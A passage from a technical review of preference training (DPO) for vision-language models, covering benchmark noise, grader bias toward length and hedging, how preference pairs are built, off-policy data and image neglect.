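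Silkie's perception gain of 100.5 points is more reliable. The standard error of the perception total is about 32, so the gain is more than twice the standard error of a difference, even between unrelated models. But Silkie's starting score was 1439.1, while Fu and colleagues measured 1487.6 for Qwen-VL-Chat in the MME paper. Li and colleagues used version 1.1 of the model, which may explain the gap. Comparing Silkie with that higher score would cut the gain almost in half, so the score before training has to come from the same model and test procedure.

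On MMHal-Bench, Silkie's score rose from 2.89 to 3.02. Over 96 questions, that is a total of about 12 rating points, which could come from two answers rising from 0 to 6. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of a model's score is 0.2, which is larger than the 0.13 gain. Scores for the eight question types are much less certain, because a single answer can move one of them by half a point.

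Silkie's MM-Vet score rose from 45.7 to 49.9, equivalent to about nine more fully correct answers. The starting score has a standard error of at most 3.4 points. Published MM-Vet totals often have much smaller margins of error, from 0.1 to 0.6 in the original results, but these reflect only GPT-4's inconsistency as a grader.

Chance matters much less on POPE because it has 9,000 questions. An accuracy of 87% would have a standard error of about 0.35 points if the questions were independent, but the true figure is somewhat higher because many questions share an image. None of these estimates includes the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

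### Losing points by ignoring the format

Li and colleagues also used DPO to train a version of Qwen-VL-Chat on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer was always the chosen one. Its MME perception score fell from 1439.1 to 1210.0. They attribute the drop to detailed answers that ignored the required format. On MM-Vet, which accepts any format, the same model scored 45.9, almost the same as before training. Much of the drop in the MME score therefore probably came from a change in how the model phrased its answers rather than from worse perception.

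Refusals have a similar effect. GPT-4V scored zero on the celebrity subtask because it declined to identify people, so that score does not show whether it could recognise them.

The problem can also make an improvement look bigger than it is. In Fu and colleagues' results, Qwen-VL-Chat answered only 35% of the calculation questions and 32.5% of the code questions correctly, although guessing would get half of them right. Some of its answers may not have begun with yes or no. If training had taught the model only to guess in the right format, its expected score would have risen by 35 points in calculation or 32.5 in code. Either increase alone would account for nearly all of Silkie's cognition gain. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but counting how many answers follow the format before and after DPO would test it.

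### What grading models reward

GPT-4, which rates the answers in MMHal-Bench, is instructed to encourage detailed analysis and reasoning. A higher rating may therefore mean that answers have become more informative, even if they are no more truthful. After Sun and colleagues applied RLHF to their 7B model, its average rating rose from 1.76 to 2.05, but its hallucination rate went from 67% to 68%. Their 13B model's rating also rose slightly, but its hallucination rate did not fall.

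Length seems to matter even more on LLaVA-Bench. When Sun and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward model, without the extra facts about each image, the LLaVA-Bench score rose from 86.3 to 93.4 and the MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8. They attribute this to longer answers. Silkie's answers on MMHal-Bench also got longer, from an average of 22.3 words to 27.3. Li and colleagues take the better rating, despite the extra length, as a sign that the answers are more faithful. But the scale also rewards extra information, so the rating alone cannot confirm this.

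Extra detail can also lower the rating. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, found that the text-only grader sometimes marked entirely correct answers as hallucinations because they mentioned details missing from the reference answer. They replaced it with GPT-4o, which could see the image, and judged the new ratings closer to human assessments. The change reversed the apparent effect of DPO on one of their models, which was trained with a mixture of fixed and newly generated pairs. Its score fell from 2.95 to 2.83 with the old grader but rose from 2.75 to 3.10 with the new one. The graders were also different models, so access to the image may not be the only reason for the reversal.

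Scores may also be inflated when the grader is related to the model that labelled the training pairs. GPT-4V chose the better answers for Silkie's training, and GPT-4 graded the results on MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench. If both favour the same style, training on GPT-4V's preferences will raise the scores GPT-4 gives. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may favour verbose but inaccurate answers.

### Fewer mistakes by saying less

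Suppose an image contains 12 labelled objects. A description mentions 10 objects, two of which are not in the image, so its CHAIR score is 20% and its coverage is 8 out of 12, or 67%. After training, the model mentions only the four most obvious objects. The CHAIR score is now a perfect 0%, but coverage has fallen to 33%.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* criticises CHAIR for this bias towards short captions. The simplest correction is to report coverage next to the hallucination score, as AMBER does. Amirloo and colleagues reported both for LLaVA 1.6-7B. DPO on the human-corrected pairs of RLHF-V raised the model's MMHal-Bench rating, given by GPT-4o, from 2.75 to 3.26 but lowered its coverage from 68.1% to 64.3%. DPO on another dataset, POVID, raised the rating to 3.07 and coverage to 73.5%. The RLHF-V model looks better on hallucination alone, although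 it leaves out more of what is in the image than the POVID model.

MMHal-Bench has the same weakness, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well. An uninformative answer without a hallucination earns 3 points. If GPT-4 followed the scale exactly, a model that answered "I can't tell" to every question would score 3.0, higher than Silkie's base model and almost as high as Silkie. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend using MMHal-Bench together with LLaVA-Bench, which measures helpfulness. Reporting answer length also helps.

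### Old tests and newer ones

Newer tests have not fully replaced the older ones. *MM-Vet v2* (2024) extends MM-Vet with questions about sequences of images and text. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on two other recent tests, MMStar and RealWorldQA, as well as on the older MME, POPE and MMHal-Bench. MMStar is a multiple-choice test that ranges from coarse perception to mathematics, and RealWorldQA covers objects and spatial relations in everyday scenes. *Beyond Logits* (November 2026) still tests LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, on MME and POPE.

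Parts of the older tests leave little room for improvement. By 2023, five models had already answered 59 of the 60 existence questions in MME correctly. On POPE, most of the models that Amirloo and colleagues trained levelled off between 86% and 88%, even when they improved elsewhere. The researchers reviewed 100 answers marked wrong and found that the official answer was itself wrong or debatable in as many as 20. At a score of 87%, faulty official answers would explain fewer than three of the 13 missing points.

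Limited room for improvement also affects comparisons between abilities. In Fu and colleagues' results, Qwen-VL-Chat already scored 170 out of 200 for colour, but only 128 for position. Limited room could therefore explain a small gain in colour after DPO, but not a small gain in position.

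## How preference pairs are built and which choices matter

Researchers use very different methods to get the two answers in a preference pair and to judge which is better. The DPO loss depends only on the contrast between the two answers, so any consistent difference between them can drive the training, including length, tone and patterns typical of the model that wrote them.

### Where the answers come from

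Some researchers collect answers from several models and rank them. Li and colleagues used GPT-4V's ratings to build VLFeedback, the dataset used to train Silkie. For a photograph taken in a barn, one model produced a long description of two cows, and another produced a short reply that mentioned a cow and a calf. GPT-4V rated the long description higher, so it became the chosen answer.

Some methods build preference pairs by correcting a model's false answers. The model in training describes an image, and a person or a stronger model corrects the mistakes. The corrected text is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one. For example, if the description wrongly puts a rider on a parked motorcycle, the correction removes the rider. RLHF-V used people to make the corrections, and HA-DPO used GPT-4.

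Another way to build a pair is to start with a true answer and add errors. For POVID, GPT-4V received an image, a question and the correct answer, and wrote a false version as the rejected answer. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) made smaller changes, such as an answer that counts six planes when four are visible. HA-DPO's rejected answers contain mistakes the model itself made, although the method is sometimes grouped with POVID.

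Both answers in a preference pair can come from the model being trained. Researchers call such answers "on-policy" and call answers the model would be very unlikely to write "off-policy". SIMA pairs an answer made by choosing the most likely word at each step with a randomly sampled one, and the same model picks the better answer. In RLAIF-V, a stronger model checks the sampled answers for hallucinations. In OPA-DPO, the model writes an answer, GPT-4V corrects it, and a round of fine-tuning before DPO makes the model more likely to produce the corrected text.

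### The VLFeedback pipeline

The 2023 version of VLFeedback has 80,258 instructions covering 65,000 images. In 2024, Li and colleagues added 2,127 instructions designed to provoke harmful answers, for a total of 82,385. About half of the instructions come from LLaVA and SVIT, two collections whose questions GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote from text descriptions of images. About a sixth concern images full of text, such as documents and logos. The rest include medical images, misleading questions and standard academic tasks.

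At least four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, answered each instruction. The pool contained GPT-4V, Qwen-VL-Chat (which later became Silkie), four LLaVA models and six other open models. GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and four answers in a single request. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, with written reasons. This cost about $0.004 per instruction, or roughly $330 for the whole dataset.

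In each pair, the answer with the higher average across the three ratings won. Four answers form six pairs, and Li and colleagues discarded any pair with tied averages, which left 399,400 pairs across all instructions. If every instruction had exactly four answers, about a fifth of the pairs were ties.

Averaging gives helpfulness as much influence as faithfulness. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, so it beats one rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4. The ethics rating seldom affects which answer wins, because nine of the 12 models averaged at least 4.6 on it. In the barn example, GPT-4V gave the long description 4 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness, despite noting that the description wrongly called the photograph black and white. It gave the short reply 1 for both because it found no calf. All the human annotators preferred the short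 reply, partly because the long one mentioned ear tags that they could not see. Overall, GPT-4V's preference matched people's in 76% of 200 comparisons, and people agreed with each other equally often.

GPT-4V also rated its own answers, giving them an average of 4.70, compared with 3.90 for Qwen-VL-Chat's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of this lead may reflect GPT-4V's bias towards its own detailed style. Most of the pairs contain no answer from Qwen-VL-Chat, the model they went on to train. If they sampled every model equally often, only one pair in six includes one.

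They trained Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs for three passes, using low-rank adapters and a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Two LLaVA-Next models, trained for one pass at a tenth of that rate, improved on five of six benchmarks. Their scores fell only on MMMU, from 37.0 to 36.9 for one and from 34.0 to 33.1 for the other.

### Picking the winner by a simple rule

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether either of two simple rules worked as well as GPT-4V's ratings. The first rule always chose the longest answer and rejected a random shorter one. The second always chose GPT-4V's answer and rejected one from another model. They reported both controls again in 2024, with different results.

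| Rule for the chosen answer | MME perception, 2023 / 2024 | MME cognition, 2023 / 2024 | MMHal-Bench, 2023 / 2024 | MM-Vet, 2023 / 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1440.5 / 1439.1 | 362.5 / 362.5 | 2.89 / 2.89 | 45.7 / 45.7 |
| Longest answer | 1393.8 / 1333.5 | 355.4 / 343.6 | 2.59 / 2.73 | 44.5 / 46.8 |
| GPT-4V's answer | 1460.9 / 1210.0 | 353.6 / 248.6 | 2.81 / 2.76 | 45.9 / 45.9 |
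| Highest rating (Silkie) | 1539.6 / 1539.6 | 397.1 / 397.1 | 3.02 / 3.02 | 49.9 / 49.9 |

Neither rule worked nearly as well as GPT-4V's ratings. Choosing the longest answer lowered every score in 2023 and all but one in 2024, so the ratings must have reflected more than length. It also lowered accuracy on two reasoning tests added in 2024, from 40.0 to 37.4 on MathVista and from 35.9 to 34.2 on MMMU.

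The results for the second rule, always choosing GPT-4V's answer, are harder to interpret. The rule raised the perception score by 20 points in 2023 but lowered it by 229 in 2024. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to format errors, but that does not explain why the earlier run did not have the same problem. Both papers give the same learning rate and number of passes. The data may have changed more than the added instructions suggest, because the average rating of one model in the pool, LLaVA-1.5-13B, also fell from 3.98 to 3.06. The size of Silkie's advantage over this control is therefore uncertain, although Silkie scores higher in both versions.

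Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers raised the perception score to 1582.5, higher than Silkie's, so learning from these answers did not in itself break the format. The damage in 2024 probably came from contrasting them with answers from other models. If GPT-4V's answer is always the preferred one, DPO can lower the loss simply by exaggerating GPT-4V's style. The fine-tuned model also beat Silkie on MMHal-Bench (3.30) and MM-Vet (50.7), but its scores fell on cognition (to 333.6), MathVista (38.9) and MMMU (34.3). Silkie improved on all three, reaching 42.5 on MathVista and 37.4 on MMMU.

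### How many pairs it takes

Li and colleagues also trained on different fractions of VLFeedback and measured MME and MM-Vet. Scores hardly changed with less than a fifth of the data (about 16,000 instructions), then rose without levelling off. MM-Vet went from 45.1 with a fifth of the data to 49.9 with all of it. Li and colleagues concluded that a model needs a minimum amount of preference data before it learns anything useful.

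The number of pairs needed seems to depend on which pairs one uses. In another experiment, the same researchers took 1,400 instructions and paired only the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each. This set clearly improved perception on MME, although it was far below the supposed threshold. A random fraction of VLFeedback contains many pairs whose ratings barely differ, so many more of them may be needed for a consistent signal.

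More data is not always better. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* found that performance dropped at 150,000 pairs. Silkie's tests stop at the full size of its dataset, so they cannot show where a decline might begin.

### Shortcuts through length and style

If the chosen answers are usually longer than the rejected ones, or use certain phrases more often, the model can widen the margin between them on many pairs by favouring length or those phrases. This is easier than checking each statement against the image.

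Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, found 1.48 times as many hedging expressions in VLFeedback's chosen answers as in its rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often.

Hedging can be appropriate when an image is unclear, so this pattern alone does not prove that the ratings were wrong. Liang and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, in which they changed only the style of 96 answers to MMHal-Bench. They made changes such as replacing "there is" with "there appears to be" and adding an opening phrase about the visual information in the image. Average ratings from three current grading models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points. Silkie's total gain on this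 benchmark was 0.13. A different model graded Silkie, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but style alone can evidently produce a change of that size.

As an alternative to a grading model, Liang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal states into many separate features, few of them active at once. They kept some features for image tokens only, some for text tokens only, and some for both. The shared features provide a score for each answer:

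$$\text{grounding} = \frac{\text{shared features active in both the answer and the image}}{\text{shared features active in the answer}}$$

The answer with the higher score became the chosen one. The candidate answers and training settings stayed the same, so only the labels differed. DPO with these labels reduced hallucinations more than DPO with a grading model's labels, on three vision-language models and three benchmarks. However, the score does not penalise omissions, so an answer that names only the most obvious object could get full marks.

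Wadhawan and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts from the pairs. They took 30,000 questions and true answers from the fine-tuning data of LLaVA-1.5 and had GPT-4o, working only from the text, introduce one kind of error into each answer. For example, it changed "The room has hard wood floors" to say that the floors are carpeted. GPT-4o followed separate instructions on what to change for each of ten types of task, including colour, counting, position and captions. It also received a list of recently used colours and numbers so that it wouldn't repeat substitutions. The result is a hard negative, a false answer that differs from the true one only in the relevant detail. Human annotators accepted 97% of 500 sampled pairs as meeting this standard.

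The following table compares the VaPR dataset with four others. Edit distance is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other.

| Dataset | Average edit distance | Average difference in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 |

In 21% of VaPR pairs, the chosen answer is longer by an average of ten tokens. A small length signal therefore remains, though it is much weaker than in the other datasets.

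DPO on VaPR raised the average over ten benchmarks by 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-VL with DPO, which may have left less room for improvement. Its 7B version improved from 80.1 to 81.1 on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial relations, and from 32.0 to 32.8 on NaturalBench, which combines similar images and questions so that a model cannot do well without using the images. Scores on MMMU fell for four of the six models, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MMMU fell as the dataset grew, from 45.7 before training to 45.3 with 3,000 pairs, 45.1 with 10,000 and 44.9 with 30,000, while most other scores rose. Wadhawan and colleagues suspect that improving the models' perception reduced their knowledge somewhat.

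Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions and true answers lowered the MM-Vet score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 71.0 to 59.0, whereas DPO raised it to 72.4. The benefit must therefore come from the contrast with the false answers.

Wadhawan and colleagues tested how the contrast between chosen and rejected answers affects training. They compared 10,000 VaPR pairs with 17,000 POVID pairs and with SIMA pairs for the same 10,000 questions as VaPR, and tracked how often the implicit reward of the chosen answer exceeded that of the rejected one. With POVID, this quickly reached 100%, which suggests that the model could identify the rejected answers by their length or style. With SIMA, it stayed near 50%. In about a fifth of the SIMA pairs, the two answers were identical, so their gradients cancelled and the model learned nothing from them. In many others, the answers were so alike that the model's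 choice between them was probably noise. VaPR fell between these extremes and gave the best average results on the four models tested. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the score on ConTextual, a test of images that contain text, rose from 39.7 to 42.3 with VaPR but fell to 38.5 with SIMA and 37.4 with POVID. The POVID pairs also use different questions, so style and length may not explain the whole difference.

Given Razin and colleagues' findings on likelihood displacement, such small edits are not a problem in themselves, as long as they change something the model represents clearly.

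The method also works when Qwen3-32B, an open model, replaces GPT-4o as the editor. The pairs differed slightly more in wording and length, but models trained on them achieved 99% of the performance of those trained on GPT-4o's pairs.

### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, argue that ordinary DPO gives too much weight to pairs that are already easy to tell apart. They made one estimate of difficulty with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and another from the log-probabilities that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives to the two answers. A pair counts as easy if the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one.

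On held-out pairs, implicit rewards rose faster during training for the easiest quarter than for the hardest quarter and stayed higher. That alone does not show harm, since any model should separate easy pairs sooner. Changing the weight given to easy pairs provides stronger evidence.

DA-DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a factor between 1 and 2, with the highest values for the easiest pairs. This eventually limits how far those pairs can move the model, but at first it increases their influence. Each pair's gradient is scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the log-ratios of the two answers. At the start $g$ is 0, so doubling $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the pair's influence. Once $g$ passes about 4.4, the pair has less influence with the larger $\beta$ than with the smaller one, and that influence then fades quickly.

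Qiu and colleagues trained mainly on BPO, a set of 180,000 pairs. Its rejected answers come from models given a weakened image or from a language model that inserted errors. They also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback. The table includes GQA, which tests reasoning about photographs, and SEED-Bench, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions.

| Model and training | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | MME cognition | LLaVA-Bench |
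|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1510.7 | 307.5 | 63.8 |
| DPO on BPO | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1409.4 | 315.0 | 70.5 |
| DA-DPO on BPO | 59.8 | 64.8 | 1406.6 | 323.2 | 75.4 |
| DPO on VLFeedback | 59.8 | 63.5 | 1368.5 | 294.2 | 72.1 |
| DA-DPO on VLFeedback | 60.3 | 65.0 | 1422.7 | 297.1 | 73.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 59.6 | 75.8 | 1580.4 | 406.4 | 80.0 |
| DPO on BPO | 55.0 | 73.7 | 1545.4 | 364.6 | 72.9 |
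| DA-DPO on BPO | 59.2 | 75.6 | 1551.4 | 381.8 | 73.7 |

DPO lowered the scores on GQA, SEED-Bench and MME perception in every case. Giving easy pairs a larger $\beta$ recovered most of the loss on GQA and SEED-Bench, but little or none of it on MME perception with BPO. It also reduced hallucinations more than plain DPO did on most tests. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on BPO, the plain DPO scores come from a model released by BPO's creators, so other training differences may affect that comparison. LLaVA-OneVision showed a similar pattern.

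VLFeedback does not improve perception in every model. Its preference pairs raised Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score by about 100 points in Silkie but lowered LLaVA's by 142. The LLaVA run used only a small sample of the pairs, fewer than Silkie needed before its scores changed, and format errors could also have contributed to the drop.

Deleting easy pairs worked less well. When the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs in BPO were removed, LLaVA's GQA score recovered to between 53.3 and 56.3, but its SEED-Bench score fell to between 50.3 and 52.2, lower than with ordinary DPO. Qiu and colleagues think that filtering also removes useful variety.

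Moderately hard pairs can work better than the hardest ones. When the researchers trained a separate model on each quarter of the data, the second-hardest quarter reduced hallucinations most on several measures, though the best quarter varied with the test and with how difficulty was estimated. They attribute the hardest quarter's weaker results to noise, because some of its "rejected" answers are correct. A pair can look difficult because the error is subtle or because the label is wrong, and neither CLIP nor LLaVA's probabilities can reliably tell these cases apart.

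### Ranking a chain of captions

A preference pair records only which of two answers is better. If a video shows a dog playing with a toy, a caption about a cat playing with a toy is wrong, but one about a cat playing with a child is worse. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, train models on the full ranking of such captions. Their work is on video, so it may not fully apply to still images.

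The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a detailed caption for each video with the help of human captions, then add one error at a time. Each new caption keeps all the earlier errors, so the ranking is clear, and has roughly the same structure and length, so there are few stylistic clues to it. They chose each error type at random from a fixed list because a model mostly altered objects and their attributes when no type was specified. The two training sets contain 8,000 of these caption chains each.

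For $n$ captions ordered from best to worst, the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i} + e^{\hat r_{i+1}} + \cdots + e^{\hat r_n}}$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the implicit reward of caption $i$. Each term asks how probable it is that a caption beats everything below it. With two captions, the formula reduces to the ordinary DPO loss.

Ranking improved only slightly on ordinary DPO on the top two captions. On a scale from 1 to 10, the relevance of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's captions rose from 7.33 to 7.46, and that of PerceptionLM-1B, a small model for images and video, from 7.57 to 7.67. On VDC, a separate captioning benchmark, ranking did not help Qwen2.5-VL. Human judges preferred PerceptionLM's captions after ranking to those after DPO for 56% of 100 videos, which could easily be chance. They preferred the ranking model's captions 61% of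 the time when the DPO model had been trained on ordinary error injection instead of the chains. The chains may therefore have contributed about as much as the ranking loss.

Ranking helped Qwen2.5-VL only when the image encoder was also trained. With a frozen encoder, relevance was 7.34 with ranking and 7.33 with DPO. The researchers infer that the language model alone could not capture the fine details that separate neighbouring captions. The same limit may apply to other preference datasets when the encoder is frozen.

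### Why answers the model would never give teach it little

Suppose a model is asked who is riding a parked motorcycle. It answers "a woman" 60% of the time, "nobody" (the correct answer) 30% of the time, and "a dog" once in 10,000 tries. A researcher pairs "nobody" as the chosen answer with "a dog" as the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, making "a dog" about 500 million times less likely lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.127. Training can therefore reduce the loss by suppressing an error the model almost never made, while the model still gives the wrong answer "a woman" 60% of the time.

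If the pair were sampled from the model, the rejected answer would probably be "a woman", so the loss would lower the probability of the model's actual mistake. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument, in which a model's most common hallucinations stay common after training on off-policy pairs.

A different problem is that training on a pair can nearly stop while the chosen answer is still very unlikely. Suppose the reference model gives an expert's answer a log-probability of −200, while its own answers are typically around −40. Training raises the log-probability of the expert's answer to −150, which gives it an implicit reward of 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the rejected answer's log-probability has not changed, the weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so the pair now contributes almost nothing.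 The expert's answer has become $e^{50}$ times more likely, but its probability is still only about $10^{-65}$, so the model will practically never write it.

Answers that the reference model is very unlikely to produce are inefficient for DPO training, but they have not been shown to be useless. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) go further in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, concluding that DPO can never teach such answers because giving them any real probability would make the KL divergence from the reference model enormous. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) repeats the argument in terms of a vanishing gradient. "Never" is too strong, because a language model gives every sequence some probability and the weight on every pair starts at 0.5, so some learning takes place. Raising the probability of an expert's wording can also make similar statements in the model's own words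 more likely, because all answers share the same parameters.

OPA-DPO addresses the problem by changing the model first. It has four steps:

1. The model answers questions about a set of images.
2. GPT-4V, which also sees a reference answer, scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the false ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers and the corrected answers makes both more likely.
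4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also serves as the new reference model. Both the reference answer and the corrected answer compete against the original one, and sentences with worse errors get more weight in the comparison with the correction.

After the third step, a corrected answer might have a log-probability near −40 instead of −200, so DPO can make it common by changing the model only modestly. Yang and colleagues reported fewer hallucinations with 4,800 examples than earlier methods produced with 16,000. The same data gave worse results without the fine-tuning step.

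They also point out a drawback of relying only on the model's own answers, as RLAIF-V does. If both answers contain the same hallucination, comparing them does nothing to remove it. A model that always puts a rider on the motorcycle will never produce the correct answer to learn from, however many times it is sampled, but an outside expert can supply that answer by correcting the model's.

Using on-policy pairs does not by itself prevent other abilities from getting worse. Wadhawan and colleagues tested a released version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with RLAIF-V. Its score rose from 64.8 to 73.1 on LLaVA-Bench but fell from 62.1 to 59.8 on CV-Bench and from 16.8 to 14.1 on ConTextual. VaPR improved all three scores, although an outside model wrote its false answers. Those answers were more probable under LLaVA than POVID's false answers were, and VaPR's true answers came from LLaVA's own fine-tuning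 data, so an answer can be close to what a model would write without coming from that model.

Blume and colleagues compared several sources of data for PerceptionLM-1B, using the same open model to generate the data and grade the captions. Ordinary error injection, which is off-policy, scored 4.90 for relevance, while three on-policy methods scored between 5.07 and 5.13, consistent with the argument above. The degraded caption chains scored 5.27, even though they were also off-policy. They did best on the order of events too, but slightly worse than two of the on-policy methods on fluency. The chains had the advantage of the ranking loss, and all the preference-trained models in the study's standard set-up received a small supervised loss on the best caption. This supervised loss keeps raising the probability of an unfamiliar caption after the pair no longer contributes much to the preference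 loss, so it may make off-policy data more useful than with DPO alone.

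## Training that ignores the image

Preference data contains shortcuts other than length and style. Both answers in a pair belong to the same image, so a model that can tell them apart by their content alone can lower the DPO loss without using the image. Since 2024, researchers have tried to prevent this image neglect by changing the loss, the images or both.

### How the loss allows image neglect

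In their work on pathology slides, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, split an answer's implicit reward into two parts. In simplified form, the split is

$$\hat r(m,q,y) = t(q,y) + v(m,q,y)$$

The text part $t$ covers everything the model has learned about the answer that holds whatever the image shows. The visual part $v$ is the rest. The margin in the DPO loss is then

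$$\hat r_w - \hat r_l = \big[t(q,y_w) - t(q,y_l)\big] + \big[v(m,q,y_w) - v(m,q,y_l)\big]$$

The loss depends only on the sum, so either bracket can reduce it.

Suppose a photograph shows a kettle on a kitchen counter and the question asks what is on the counter. The chosen answer is "a kettle" and the rejected one is "a penguin". The model was already very unlikely to answer "a penguin", but training can still widen the margin by making that answer even less likely for any question about a kitchen, with or without a photograph, and even when the photograph does show a penguin. If this brings the text part of the margin to 3, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.049 and the weight on the pair drops from 0.5 to 0.047, less than a tenth of its original value. The pair then does little to train the model to use the image.

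A plausible rejected answer, such as "a toaster" for a photograph of a kitchen, is better because many kitchens have one. But "a toaster" also needs to be the chosen answer for some other photographs, or the model can learn to avoid it without using the image.

### DPO with the images removed

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO needs the images. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs from VLFeedback, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, with the one trained without images perhaps slightly ahead.

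DPO with images had only raised the rating from 2.11 to 2.28, though, and a score on this test has a standard error of about 0.2, so there was little gain to lose by removing the images. The experiment suggests that the images contributed little in this case, but it cannot show that DPO never uses them. It also did not include a broad test of perception such as MME, where Silkie gained most. Adding more pairs did not improve the results of ordinary DPO on MMHal-Bench, which also suggests that the images contributed little.

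### Pairs in which only the image differs

The method that Wang and colleagues proposed, mDPO, adds a comparison between two images for the same answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w) - \hat r(m_l,q,y_w)\big)$$

Here $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ is a random crop covering less than a fifth of it. The text part $t(q,y_w)$ appears on both sides and cancels, so this loss can fall only if the answer's probability depends on the image.

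The anchor term keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0, so this term rises from 0.693 to 0.854 if the chosen answer's implicit reward falls from 0 to −0.3. The full mDPO loss adds these two terms to the ordinary DPO loss.

They trained Bunny with each term removed in turn. Object HalBench, in the last column, applies CHAIR to detailed image descriptions.

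| Training | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and conditional loss | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The conditional loss helped more than the anchor, but using both raised the rating by much more than the sum of their separate gains. This is probably because the conditional loss, like the DPO loss, can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, and the anchor prevents this.

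About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from the 12 questions with false premises, such as questions about absent objects. The average rating of answers to these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about attributes, the average fell from 3.92 before training to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO, but 12 questions are too few to establish a decline.

Bunny also described less of each image. Its coverage on AMBER was 75.6% before training, 74.1% after DPO and 67.4% after mDPO, while the share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell from 64.9% to 37.7%. LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage instead rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%, and the share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 24.5%.

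A later evaluation in *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a larger decline. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, an mDPO version of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 47.3, compared with 58.2 for the original model. With the 13B model, the score fell from 61.2 to 55.7.

### Whether a damaged image is too easy

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, object that a cropped or noisy image has no definite relation to the answer. A model can learn to reject images that look damaged without checking whether the answer fits them. In the kitchen example, the model could lower the conditional loss by making "a kettle" less likely for any image that looks like an extreme close-up. If the crop still contains the kettle, the loss penalises a correct answer.

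Wang and colleagues' comparison of rejected images partly supports this. With unrelated images, which are very easy to reject, 40.7% of Bunny's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a hallucination, compared with 27.0% for the small crops. Larger crops, covering 20% to 50% of the image, gave 33.7%. Mild changes to the image gave 32.3%, perhaps because the altered image often fitted the answer just as well.

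*MCM-DPO* (2025), which trains models to write alternative text for images, reports that rejected images generally work better when they resemble the original. A moderate amount of noise worked best, but the differences were small on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. Noise scored 39.5, a completely black image 39.4 and a crop 39.2. The black image did clearly worse than noise on CIDEr, another overlap measure, scoring 200.4 against 208.0. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that any single rejected image is too narrow, and ranks the original above several varied ones.

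mDPO must teach models more than how to detect damaged images, because it also reduced hallucinations on Object HalBench and AMBER, whose photographs are intact. At least for Bunny, some of that reduction came from saying less, but LLaVA hallucinated less without losing coverage.

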